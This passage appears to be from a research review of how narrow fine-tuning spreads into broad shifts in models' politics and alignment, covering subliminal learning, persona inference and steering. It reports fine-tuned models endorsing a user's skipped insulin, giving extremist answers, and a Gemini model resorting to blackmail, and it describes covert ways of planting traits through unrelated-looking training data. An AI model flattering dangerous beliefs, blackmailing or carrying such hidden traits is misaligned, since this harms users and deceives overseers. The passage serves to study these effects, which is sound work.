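Both models also became more willing to agree with dangerous beliefs. The researchers wrote 40 messages from users with delusions or harmful plans and scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 originally, 0.58 after training on the wellness tone and 0.10 after training on false answers. When a user had skipped insulin because of supposedly blocked chakras, the model trained on false answers encouraged the idea. The user had supplied the spiritual claim, so this example doesn't show that the model would make such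 a claim unprompted.

### Fine-tuning compared with examples in a prompt

To see what fine-tuning adds, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its prompt. They also told it to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". This explicit instruction to generalise makes the comparison stricter. They repeated the test with five random draws of examples.

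On new economics questions, prompting came close to matching fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21 when placed in the prompt and −0.26 when used for fine-tuning, while left-leaning examples produced +0.17 and +0.24. On other subjects, prompting had a much larger effect with left-leaning examples than with right-leaning ones. Averaged over the ten categories, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced a shift of +0.15, over three quarters of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples produced −0.01, compared with −0.21 from fine-tuning.

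The researchers conclude that prompting shows the direction of the later shift but not its size. That holds for left-leaning economics but not reliably for right-leaning economics. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the model 0.11 to the left when used in the prompt but 0.31 to the right when used for fine-tuning, an amplification of −0.42.

Some of the gap may come from the number of examples, since the prompted model saw five and the fine-tuned one 200. Berczi, Kim and colleagues varied this number in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by putting harmless biographical facts about Hitler, phrased as first-person answers, into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler in half of its answers, and its answers to unrelated questions became more harmful as the number grew. A test with five examples could miss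 a change of this kind. But with other narrow datasets, such as one of bird names, up to 90 examples in the prompt had essentially no effect, although fine-tuning on such data had produced broad changes.

Graham and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting with two datasets from other researchers. One consists of answers in which an AI claims to be conscious, which Chua and colleagues (2026) had used to fine-tune GPT-4.1. Across 20 related preferences and opinions, the fine-tuned model expressed the expected view 31.5% of the time and the prompted model 27.4%, but the two differed widely on some of them. The prompted model expressed a desire for more power in 87% of answers, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned model. It expressed approval of AI improving itself in 50% of answers, compared with 94% for the fine-tuned model.

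The other dataset was the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The model's average alignment score was 94 out of 100 with examples in the prompt, compared with 88 after fine-tuning. Prompting also didn't produce the most extreme political answers. This may be because the original model's safety training still applies when the examples are only in the prompt.

### A second model, survey questions and mixed data

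The researchers repeated the training on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google. Left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04, the same directions as in GPT-4.1. But balanced economics, the control, moved Gemma by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning version did, which weakens the right-leaning result.

This is partly because Gemma started left of centre in all ten categories, and balanced training brought each score to between 0.51 and 0.55, nearer the middle. The forced-choice test, where the model has to pick a side, separates the models better and shows a rightward effect in Gemma that is not visible in the scores for its free-form answers. Gemma originally chose the left-coded answer 39% of the time. This fell to 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training, and rose to 46% after left-leaning training.

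GPT-4.1's answers to the OpinionQA survey questions shifted only slightly. The researchers scored how closely the answers matched those of Democrats and those of Republicans, where 1 is a perfect match, and subtracted the Republican score from the Democratic one. The difference was 0.05 before fine-tuning, 0.01 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 0.07 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. Answers about guns shifted most, and those about trust in science hardly changed.

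After right-leaning training, the gap narrowed because the model's match with Republicans rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while its match with Democrats stayed at 0.71. Balanced training raised both figures, so some of the change may come from less certain answers, which are seldom very far from any group's.

Adding neutral data weakened the shifts but did not eliminate them. The researchers mixed the 200 economics examples with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, +0.10, and was still significantly to the left in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank to −0.02, and its shifts remained significant only for the environment and for science and technology.

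The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's left lean, which would make a rightward shift easier to dilute. That is plausible, but they didn't train a copy on the ordinary examples alone. If those examples moved the model slightly left, they would offset part of the rightward shift and add to the leftward one.

### An ideology or a loss of restraint

The simplest explanation for these results is that the model learns an ideology from the economics answers and applies it to other topics. If so, right-leaning training should make it more extreme on the right but not on the left. The researchers wrote 85 prompts to elicit hard-right views, such as race science, and 85 to elicit hard-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1. The last column comes from a separate test with eight neutral questions such as "What do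 you think about immigrants?"

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Academic economics, right | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Academic economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Academic economics, left | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Practical finance, right | 0.39 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Practical finance, balanced | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0% |
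| Practical finance, left | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0% |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics raised the hard-left score from 0.11 to 0.31, slightly more than it raised the hard-right score, which would not happen if the model had learned a coherent right-wing ideology. Fine-tuning on balanced economics also raised both scores, although that material contains no partisan position to learn. Much of the rise must therefore be a general loss of restraint. Earlier research cited by Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless. Many of these prompts also state the extreme claim as a premise or ask the model to argue for it, so a model can score high just by complying with the request.

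A political effect remains when the slanted models are compared with balanced ones. The right-leaning finance model scored 0.17 above the balanced finance model on the hard-right prompts but only 0.01 above it on the hard-left ones. The left-leaning finance model showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.09 below the balanced model on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 above it on the hard-left ones. The academic models fit this pattern less well, since the right-leaning and balanced economics models tied on the hard-right prompts. When that test was repeated with five answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, on a scale reversed so that higher means more extreme.

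The neutral questions are better evidence because they don't prompt an extreme answer. The balanced models never gave one, but the right-leaning economics model did 28% of the time, and 70% of the time when asked about Jewish people. Loss of restraint alone can't explain that difference. The average is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 7% to 48%, because it comes from only eight questions. They cover frequent targets of the far right, such as transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership. The left-leaning models may have scored low only because no question covered likely targets of the far left, such as landlords or billionaires.

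Even the political shift may not reflect an ideology in the ordinary sense. The researchers also asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time, the right-leaning economics model 49.0% and the left-leaning one 36.1%. The right-leaning model also chose "starboard" more often. Political views give no reason to prefer starboard, so the training must have strengthened some associations between words as well.

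Graham and colleagues think the models adopted specific characters that depend on the data, rather than simply becoming right-wing, but say they don't yet know the mechanism. The right-leaning economics model engaged with race science when a question presented it in academic terms, but resisted conspiracy theories. This behaviour fits a dry, professorial character better than a party loyalist. The data may have encouraged this character, because the researchers generated the answers by telling a model to write as an economist who emphasises market efficiency.

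### The judge and the choice of questions

GPT-4.1 judged the free-form answers of models fine-tuned from it. Comparing scores before and after training cancels any constant bias in the judge, but different judges' scores can still imply shifts of different sizes. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the three judges' scores agreed much more closely on models' positions than on their shifts. The lowest rank correlation between two judges was 0.91 for positions, but only 0.38 for one kind of shift. Using several judges is therefore more useful for measuring shifts than for measuring positions.

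A judge's bias may also vary along the scale. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of the judge used here, was the furthest left of three judge models. The judges did not place a balanced answer at the centre, and they penalised right-leaning answers heavily. If GPT-4.1 does the same, a given change in an answer may move the score more on the right half of the scale than on the left, so shifts of −0.19 and +0.17 may not reflect equally large changes in what the models wrote.

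The forced-choice test avoids this problem because a program can score the answers by letter, without a judge. Across all 159 questions, the right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded answer 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-leaning one 84%. The right-leaning finance model chose it 31% of the time and the left-leaning one 78%. Forced choices may exaggerate the differences users would see in conversation.

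The choice of questions is a separate limitation, because the researchers picked the categories by hand and acknowledge that they could catch only the shifts they had thought to look for. The choice also affects how widely a shift seems to spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, ideological shifts shrank as questions moved further in meaning from the training topic. Training on right-leaning economics broadly fits this pattern, with a shift of −0.32 on criminal justice and −0.13 on cultural taste, but training on left-leaning economics shifted both by 0.20.

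None of the ten political categories covered religion or metaphysics, and the researchers asked only the food-safety models the questions on religion. Training on right-leaning finance could therefore have made GPT-4.1 more sympathetic to religious belief, as a conservative character might be, without changing any reported score.

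## Training on tastes, writing style or another language

Training a model on a list of favourite sports teams, a different writing style or another language can change its answers about politics, morals or religion. Unlike slanted economics answers, this training data contains no arguments from which the model could pick up a political side.

Some of these changes are directed, meaning the answers move towards a position people would associate with the training data. Others are only disturbances, in which the answers change without such a pattern. The best way to tell them apart is to train two copies of a model on contrasting data. If both copies change in the same way, the cause must be something the two datasets share.

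### Favourite teams and unpopular tastes

In Terry's sports experiment, one model learned from the names of 99 Southern teams and the other from 98 coastal ones. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

The prediction failed. Terry tested it with nine questions fixed in advance, each with a scale from 0 to 9, on subjects such as abortion, gun rights, climate change, the two main US parties and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. On eight of them, the original model gave a single rating a probability of over 95%. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers much more widely and resembled each other on most questions. They supported the Second Amendment more than the original model did, which is a conservative position, but they also supported abortion.

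Terry's suggestion that the models learned to state opinions works best for questions where the original model answered 5, as it did for ICE, social welfare and the Republican Party. A 5 is neutral, so a model that has learned to state opinions should move away from it, and both fine-tuned models often rated ICE 0. But a model with an opinion should also give roughly the same rating each time. The Southern model's ratings of the Democratic Party included both 0 and 7, which looks more like incoherence. Neither explanation involves the South or the coasts, and both probably apply, but to different questions.

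This is therefore a clear case of disturbance. Terry would have needed a copy trained on equally short factual answers, such as capital cities, to find the cause. If that copy's political ratings had spread just as widely, the cause would be repetitive one-line training rather than the expression of preferences. Tastes could still carry political information despite this result. A favourite team may be too weak a clue, because professional teams mostly play in big cities, which tend to vote Democratic even in the South.

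Other tastes have had a more consistent effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on statements of liking unpopular music, architecture and atmospheres. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original insecure-code research. Woodruff varied the preferences and concluded that their unpopularity was the cause. This was a directed shift towards harmful answers, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Woodruff didn't measure political stance, so the result doesn't show whether the model also moved left or right.

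### Evolution in the style of Trump's tweets

One experiment varied the writing style of the training text while keeping the subject the same. A researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The researcher then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, on the originals, and on a half-and-half mix, and gave each copy the Political Compass Test ten times.

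The copy trained on the Trump-style excerpts scored significantly more authoritarian. The copy trained on the mix shifted in the same direction, but less. To check that the rewriting hadn't added political content, the researcher had GPT-4o-mini label every excerpt on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. It labelled almost all of them neutral, and of the rest, it labelled more left-wing than right-wing.

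This check has two weaknesses. The labels run from left to right, but the model moved on the test's other axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian. A passage on natural selection that mocked weak animals and praised strong ones could be labelled neutral and still carry an authoritarian message. The second weakness is that GPT-4o-mini judged its own rewriting.

The shift looks directed, since it went the way one would expect from Trump's style and shrank when the researcher diluted the data. But the experiment didn't test a contrasting style, such as the same excerpts rewritten as tweets by a liberal politician, so it can't rule out that any blunt, emphatic style would have the same effect. This is a particular concern because the test offers no neutral option and its scores also move after training on neutral text.

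The researcher suggested that writing style might also help explain why assistants lean left, if raters prefer a style that models associate with left-wing authors. One commenter doubted this. They argued that a model trained only to be helpful, knowledgeable and direct would be more likely to avoid politics, and that developers had deliberately trained their models away from right-wing statements. Neither the researcher nor the commenter tested the style explanation.

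*Assert, don't describe* (2026) compares contrasting styles more directly. It reports training small models on sets of 100 passages that either had or lacked some linguistic feature, and then measuring their support for animal welfare. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.774 before training, 0.805 after training on assertive passages, and 0.663 after training on hedged ones. Passages rich in moral vocabulary raised the score to 0.891, though moral words add content as well as style. Most features lowered Llama's score whether they were present or absent, so some of the change was a general effect of fine-tuning. The gap between the assertive and hedged versions is better evidence that style itself affected the score.

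### Subliminal learning

Another commenter on the Trump experiment asked how it differed from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. If GPT-4o-mini left hidden traces in the rewritten text, GPT-4.1 might have learned from those rather than from the style.

Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing any reference to owls from the lists, they fine-tuned a student model on them. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

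The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write. One hypothesis is that some numbers and words are entangled in the network, so training the student to make certain numbers more likely also makes the word "owl" more likely. Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they excluded from training the tokens in the lists where the teacher and student would have made different predictions.

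van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a copy of itself that had instructions to love Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control trained on lists from a teacher without instructions. People reading such data would probably notice nothing. When the researchers trained a classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance.

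Van der Weijden and colleagues didn't ask the students about policy, so their results don show whether a student that names a favourite politician also holds that politician's views. The training also disrupted Qwen's answers. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured them, and across the animal experiments, the share of its replies that properly named a favourite fell from about 99% to 50%. It also refused fewer questions about politicians, so part of what it learned was to take a side more readily.

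A student model may pick up a slightly different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours. Students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and their preference for these often grew more than their preference for the favourite itself. If views spread the same way, a teacher with one conservative opinion might pass on a similar one.

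Subliminal learning also depends heavily on the training method, the system prompt and the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of the small added matrices that LoRA uses. With LoRA, it was strongest at an intermediate matrix size that varied by animal. After one fine-tuning run with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, Qwen's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt but only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The rate before training was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in a Ministral model.

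Even if the effect is an artifact, it may still do harm, because LoRA is a common method for narrow fine-tuning and a company's chatbot often runs under the same system prompt in training and in use. Researchers have also found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, whose method isn't public.

Paraphrased text can carry such traces too. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that another model rated as faithful. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on these paraphrases, chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a control trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The rise was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins.

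The commenter's objection is therefore reasonable, but Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 are different models, and Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer between different models as mixed. The Trump-style text also has an obvious style that GPT-4.1 could learn, so hidden traces aren't needed to explain the shift. The commenter proposed a good test, which is to repeat the experiment with a pair of models that don't show subliminal learning, such as a Qwen model and a GPT model. If GPT-4.1 still became more authoritarian after a Qwen model had done the rewriting, the visible style would be the likely cause.

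### Passing on a group's opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to the question of political and religious views. They chose OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagree, with the groups defined by party, education or religion. They then trained base models on 11 mixtures of the two majorities' answers, from none of the first group's to all of them. The agreement score is

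$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. A model that sides with the first group on 60 questions and the second on 40 scores 0.6.

The score also moved towards the group the data favoured on questions the training didn't cover, but it moved less than on covered questions and changed little further at the most lopsided mixtures. This is strong evidence of a directed shift, because the format stayed the same while the balance of opinions changed in steps. The result averages over party, education and religion, so it doesn't show the effect for religion alone. Agreeing with a religious group's majority on a survey also isn't the same as professing its faith.

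Liu and colleagues then used their fine-tuned Llama models as teachers to generate task data with no explicit opinion questions. Smaller students trained on these data picked up the teachers' leanings. The students included Qwen and OLMo models as well as a Llama, which suggests that related starting weights may not always be necessary for this transfer. This result matters more to developers than the transfer of a favourite animal, because many companies train small models on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks.

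### Raters' traits in preference data

Human raters' political and religious views might affect how they rate even harmless conversations. Researchers tested this in a small experiment with PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people in many countries. They took about 600 pairs of better- and worse-rated answers from each of four countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and excluded conversations in which raters had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs. They then compared each copy's answers with public opinion in all four countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

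The models showed no reliable sign of moving towards the opinions of their raters' countries. The table shows how much better each model matched its raters' country than it matched the other three countries on average, and all the confidence intervals include zero.

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

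Even the signs in the table mean little, because all four models matched American and British opinion (about 0.74) better than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). A model with those scores would show an advantage of about +0.02 for the first two countries and a disadvantage for the others even if it had not been trained on anyone's ratings. Comparing different models on the same country is more informative, and the British-trained model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean-trained model did.

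The ratings had a slight effect on style. The American-trained model used more colons and the British-trained one more question marks. But a classifier using 22 style features could tell the two models' texts apart only 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 texts were American.

The experiment shows neither a directed shift in opinions nor much disturbance. It was a weak test, because it used a tiny model, few pairs, and raters' nationality as a proxy for their views. Experiments with model judges show that ratings can carry a hidden preference under more favourable conditions. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge instructed to love cats then labelled as preferred the list whose probability those instructions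 raised most, and as rejected the list whose probability they raised least. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control. Swapping the preferred and rejected lists lowered it by 7.9, which is good evidence that the labels determined the direction of the shift.

Magistrali and colleagues used up to 30,000 pairs and deliberately picked the extremes. A human rater's politics would affect ratings of ordinary answers much less systematically. Deliberate selection also works on real preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 so that they favoured sycophancy or misalignment but appeared unrelated to either. DPO on these pairs increased the intended trait in several models, compared with training on a random selection.

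A judge's scores can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, but the known effects are small. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student's preference moved reliably towards that animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. In one of the stronger cases, changing the judge changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 18%, but hardly changed which animals the student named when asked. Kim and Choi also used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that these dispositions did show in the students' answers.

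### From one language to another

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) studied whether training in one language changes the values a model expresses in another. They fine-tuned mT5, a family of small multilingual models that fill gaps in text, on passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They also fine-tuned the models on English news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets.

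The test had 237 items in 13 languages, based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For an item such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", the researchers checked whether the model gave "important" or "unimportant" the higher probability. Training on only 2,000 sentences changed 7% to 35% of the answers when the sentences came from Wikipedia or news, and 9% to 43% when they came from the Bible or Quran. Among the news sources, Reuters, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers.

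The researchers also compared how many answers each source changed in each survey category. These counts differed most for religious values, which suggests that the Bible and the Quran affected those answers differently. But the comparison counts changes and ignores their direction, so it doesn't show that the Bible made answers more Christian or the Quran made them more Islamic. An answer could also flip after only a small change in the probabilities of the two words, if they were nearly equal to begin with.

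Most of the other evidence points to disturbance. For a given test language, the same answers tended to change whatever the training language, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. Choenni and colleagues also identified the training sentences that most influenced each change. When training in two languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of each other. That share should have been much larger if the meaning of the sentences had caused the change. The Bible and the Quran did move the answers in Korean and Indonesian differently, which is some sign of direction, but the researchers doubt that meaning was the main cause.

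Later work with larger chat models and openly political data found a much clearer pattern. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO and English party manifestos to move two models to the left or right. They asked for the models' views on 239 policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted almost uniformly in all five languages, although the training data were already about politics. If a company fine-tunes a model only in English, any change in its political answers will probably reach German or Spanish users too. Weeber and colleagues tested only Western European languages, so the same may not hold for Korean or Farsi.

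## Why a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on answers about economics can change what it says about prisons, and training it on insecure code can lead it to praise dictators. These effects are harder to explain than a model trained on English manifestos stating the same opinions in German, which isn't surprising. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues said the reason for them was contested. Most proposed explanations fall into four groups.

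| Explanation | What training does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona inference | Makes the model more like the kind of speaker who would give the training answers | Other answers move towards that speaker's usual views, and the same answers have less effect when the context gives an innocent reason for them |
| Shared directions | Moves one concept in the model's internal activity, and overlapping concepts move with it | The size of the spillover depends on the overlap, even if no type of person connects the topics |
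| Lost restraint | Weakens habits of hedging and refusing | The model takes sides more often, whichever way the data lean |
| Lost coherence | Disrupts the model's opinions and abilities | Answers vary more and contradict the model's own reasons, whichever way the data lean |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Persona inference and shared directions are especially hard to separate, because a persona may itself be a direction. Persona inference links topics on which the same people tend to hold both views, while shared directions can link topics for any reason, including a chance overlap in vocabulary.

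Results from Kim and colleagues show how a shared direction would work. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the directions for consciousness and for attributing minds to non-human things had a cosine similarity of about 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Moving the model's activity 10 units along the consciousness direction therefore also moves it about 2.6 units along the mind-attribution direction.

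### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Suppose a model can answer as either of two personas, a careful assistant $A$ with a probability of 95% and a reckless one $B$ with 5%. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after $n$ training answers:

$$\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(A\mid D)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}$$

Here $D$ is the training data, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a prompt and its answer. The odds of the reckless persona start at 5/95, or 0.053. If each answer is only 1.2 times as likely from the reckless persona, each one multiplies the odds by 1.2. After 16 answers the odds have grown about 18.5-fold, to 0.97, which is roughly even. After 32 answers, the probability of the reckless persona has risen from 5% to about 95%.

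The model's views on other topics then change too. Suppose the careful persona endorses censorship in 1% of its answers and the reckless persona in 21%. The model endorses censorship in 2% of its answers at the start of fine-tuning and in 11% once the two personas are equally likely, even though no training answer mentions censorship. The model's views don't change on topics where the two personas agree.

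The formula also explains the control in the insecure-code experiment, in which the user asks for vulnerable code for a security course. A careful assistant would supply the code in that case, so both personas are about equally likely to give each answer, and the odds between them stay about the same.

This illustration does not model gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Repeating an answer adds no evidence under Bayes' rule, but Graham and colleagues trained on the same examples four times, and each pass can move the weights further. The learning rate also affects training but does not appear in the formula. According to the formula, neutral examples should have no effect because both personas are equally likely to produce them, yet adding 200 of them roughly halved the shift caused by training GPT-4.1 on left-leaning economics. Ordinary helpful answers may slightly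 favour the original assistant, which could explain this, but nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops persona inference into a general account of AI assistants. All three researchers work at Anthropic, and they present the idea as a synthesis of earlier work. On their account, a base model learns to write in the voices of many characters because predicting human text requires it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

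Some of their evidence involves no example answers. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it implausible that training rewarded this goal, which is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

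Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete, and its strictest form seems somewhat too strong to them. In that form, fine-tuning only changes the probabilities of characters the base model had already learned. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many such messages, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected them. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters.

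Assistant training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks. They made up under 1% of the features in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, but they often concern refusals and questions about the model's emotions. Denying consciousness is closely related to both, so a model's denial may not come from any character in its pretraining text.

A more serious objection is that the account can fit too many results. Marks and colleagues warn that training a model to deny moral status could backfire, because the model might come to portray an Assistant that believes it has moral status and is lying. But the model might instead come to portray a materialist who sincerely denies that machines have minds and would probably doubt God as well. The liar and the materialist would have quite different views on religion, and the account gives no way to predict which one the model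 will portray. The account also allows for mistakes in portraying a character, which is how Marks and colleagues explained Claude Haiku 4.5 calling 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct. If any strange answer can be attributed to either a strange character or a poor portrayal, few answers can refute the account.

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* reports a more demanding test. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's dataset, changing only which model had written the answers. When trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. It largely lost both habits when trained on other models' answers. But a third Gemini trait, expressing distress after users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, hardly depended on who had written the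 answers. If the model had inferred one "Gemini" persona, all three traits should have changed together. However, doubts about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers in the training data, which the researchers count as mild evidence for persona-type explanations.

### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested persona inference by changing the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model answered questions in four fields, including code and sport, and then processed each answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same each time, the difference in activity reflects the described speaker rather than the content.

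For each field, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that captured most of this difference. Together they form a subspace. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore represented reckless speakers similarly across fields before any harmful fine-tuning. What the fields shared was mostly distinct from a subspace that Nadaf built from differences in writing style, with an overlap of only 0.18.

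The table shows what happened when Nadaf removed or added the persona subspace.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the model's activity throughout | 0.0% | 27.7% with no intervention, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Subspace added to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | None with a random direction added |
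| Harmful fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no intervention |

The weight gradient is the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights. Removing the subspace from the gradient stops certain weights from changing along its directions, but the model can still use those directions while it processes text, and other changes to the weights can activate them. That may be why this intervention did nothing. The comparison isn't exact, because Nadaf trained fewer parts of the network in these runs.

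In this experiment, removing the subspace during training is more informative than adding it. The training data described no persona, yet the harmful training had no broad effect without the subspace. Nadaf found the subspace by describing a speaker as reckless, so adding it is a little like giving the model that description again.

However, removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow lesson, as the model's score for giving the bad advice it was being trained on fell from 0.90 to zero. A lesson that a model never learns can't spread, so the experiment doesn't show that the subspace is responsible only for the spread. Nadaf also derived the score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made all the answers safer would lower it. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%, so the persona seems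 to matter more for forming the broad behaviour than for expressing it.

Nadaf's measurements of the first training step also allow other explanations. Every kind of real text pushed the model somewhat towards misaligned answers, and ordinary chat did so slightly more than insecure code. The purpose of the code made a difference only in comparisons where the code was the same. Nadaf concludes that the model draws on an existing representation of the speaker, in addition to a general drift that the study does not explain.

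These findings come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the persona subspace could have arisen in either stage of training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also report a persona direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. According to Nadaf, steering a 7B model away from this direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while removing the direction during training reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. The 7B result comes from a single run per condition, but it suggests that steering away from the direction doesn't always reduce misalignment.

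*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about the whole phenomenon. It reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models permanently, but traces much of this effect to the length of the answers. It finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. Nadaf replies that the length problem lay in the good examples generated for the paper, and that correcting it removed the apparent cure but not the misalignment.

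### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for personas without specifying one in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity, using text from the model's original training. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the model was trained on bad advice, steered the model along each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

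The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed them. Because the autoencoder was trained using pre-training text, the result fits the idea that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned.

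Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, and which features became active depended on the fine-tuning data. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could cause such errors. Persona inference, unlike lost restraint alone, predicts this variety, because different bad answers suggest different speakers.

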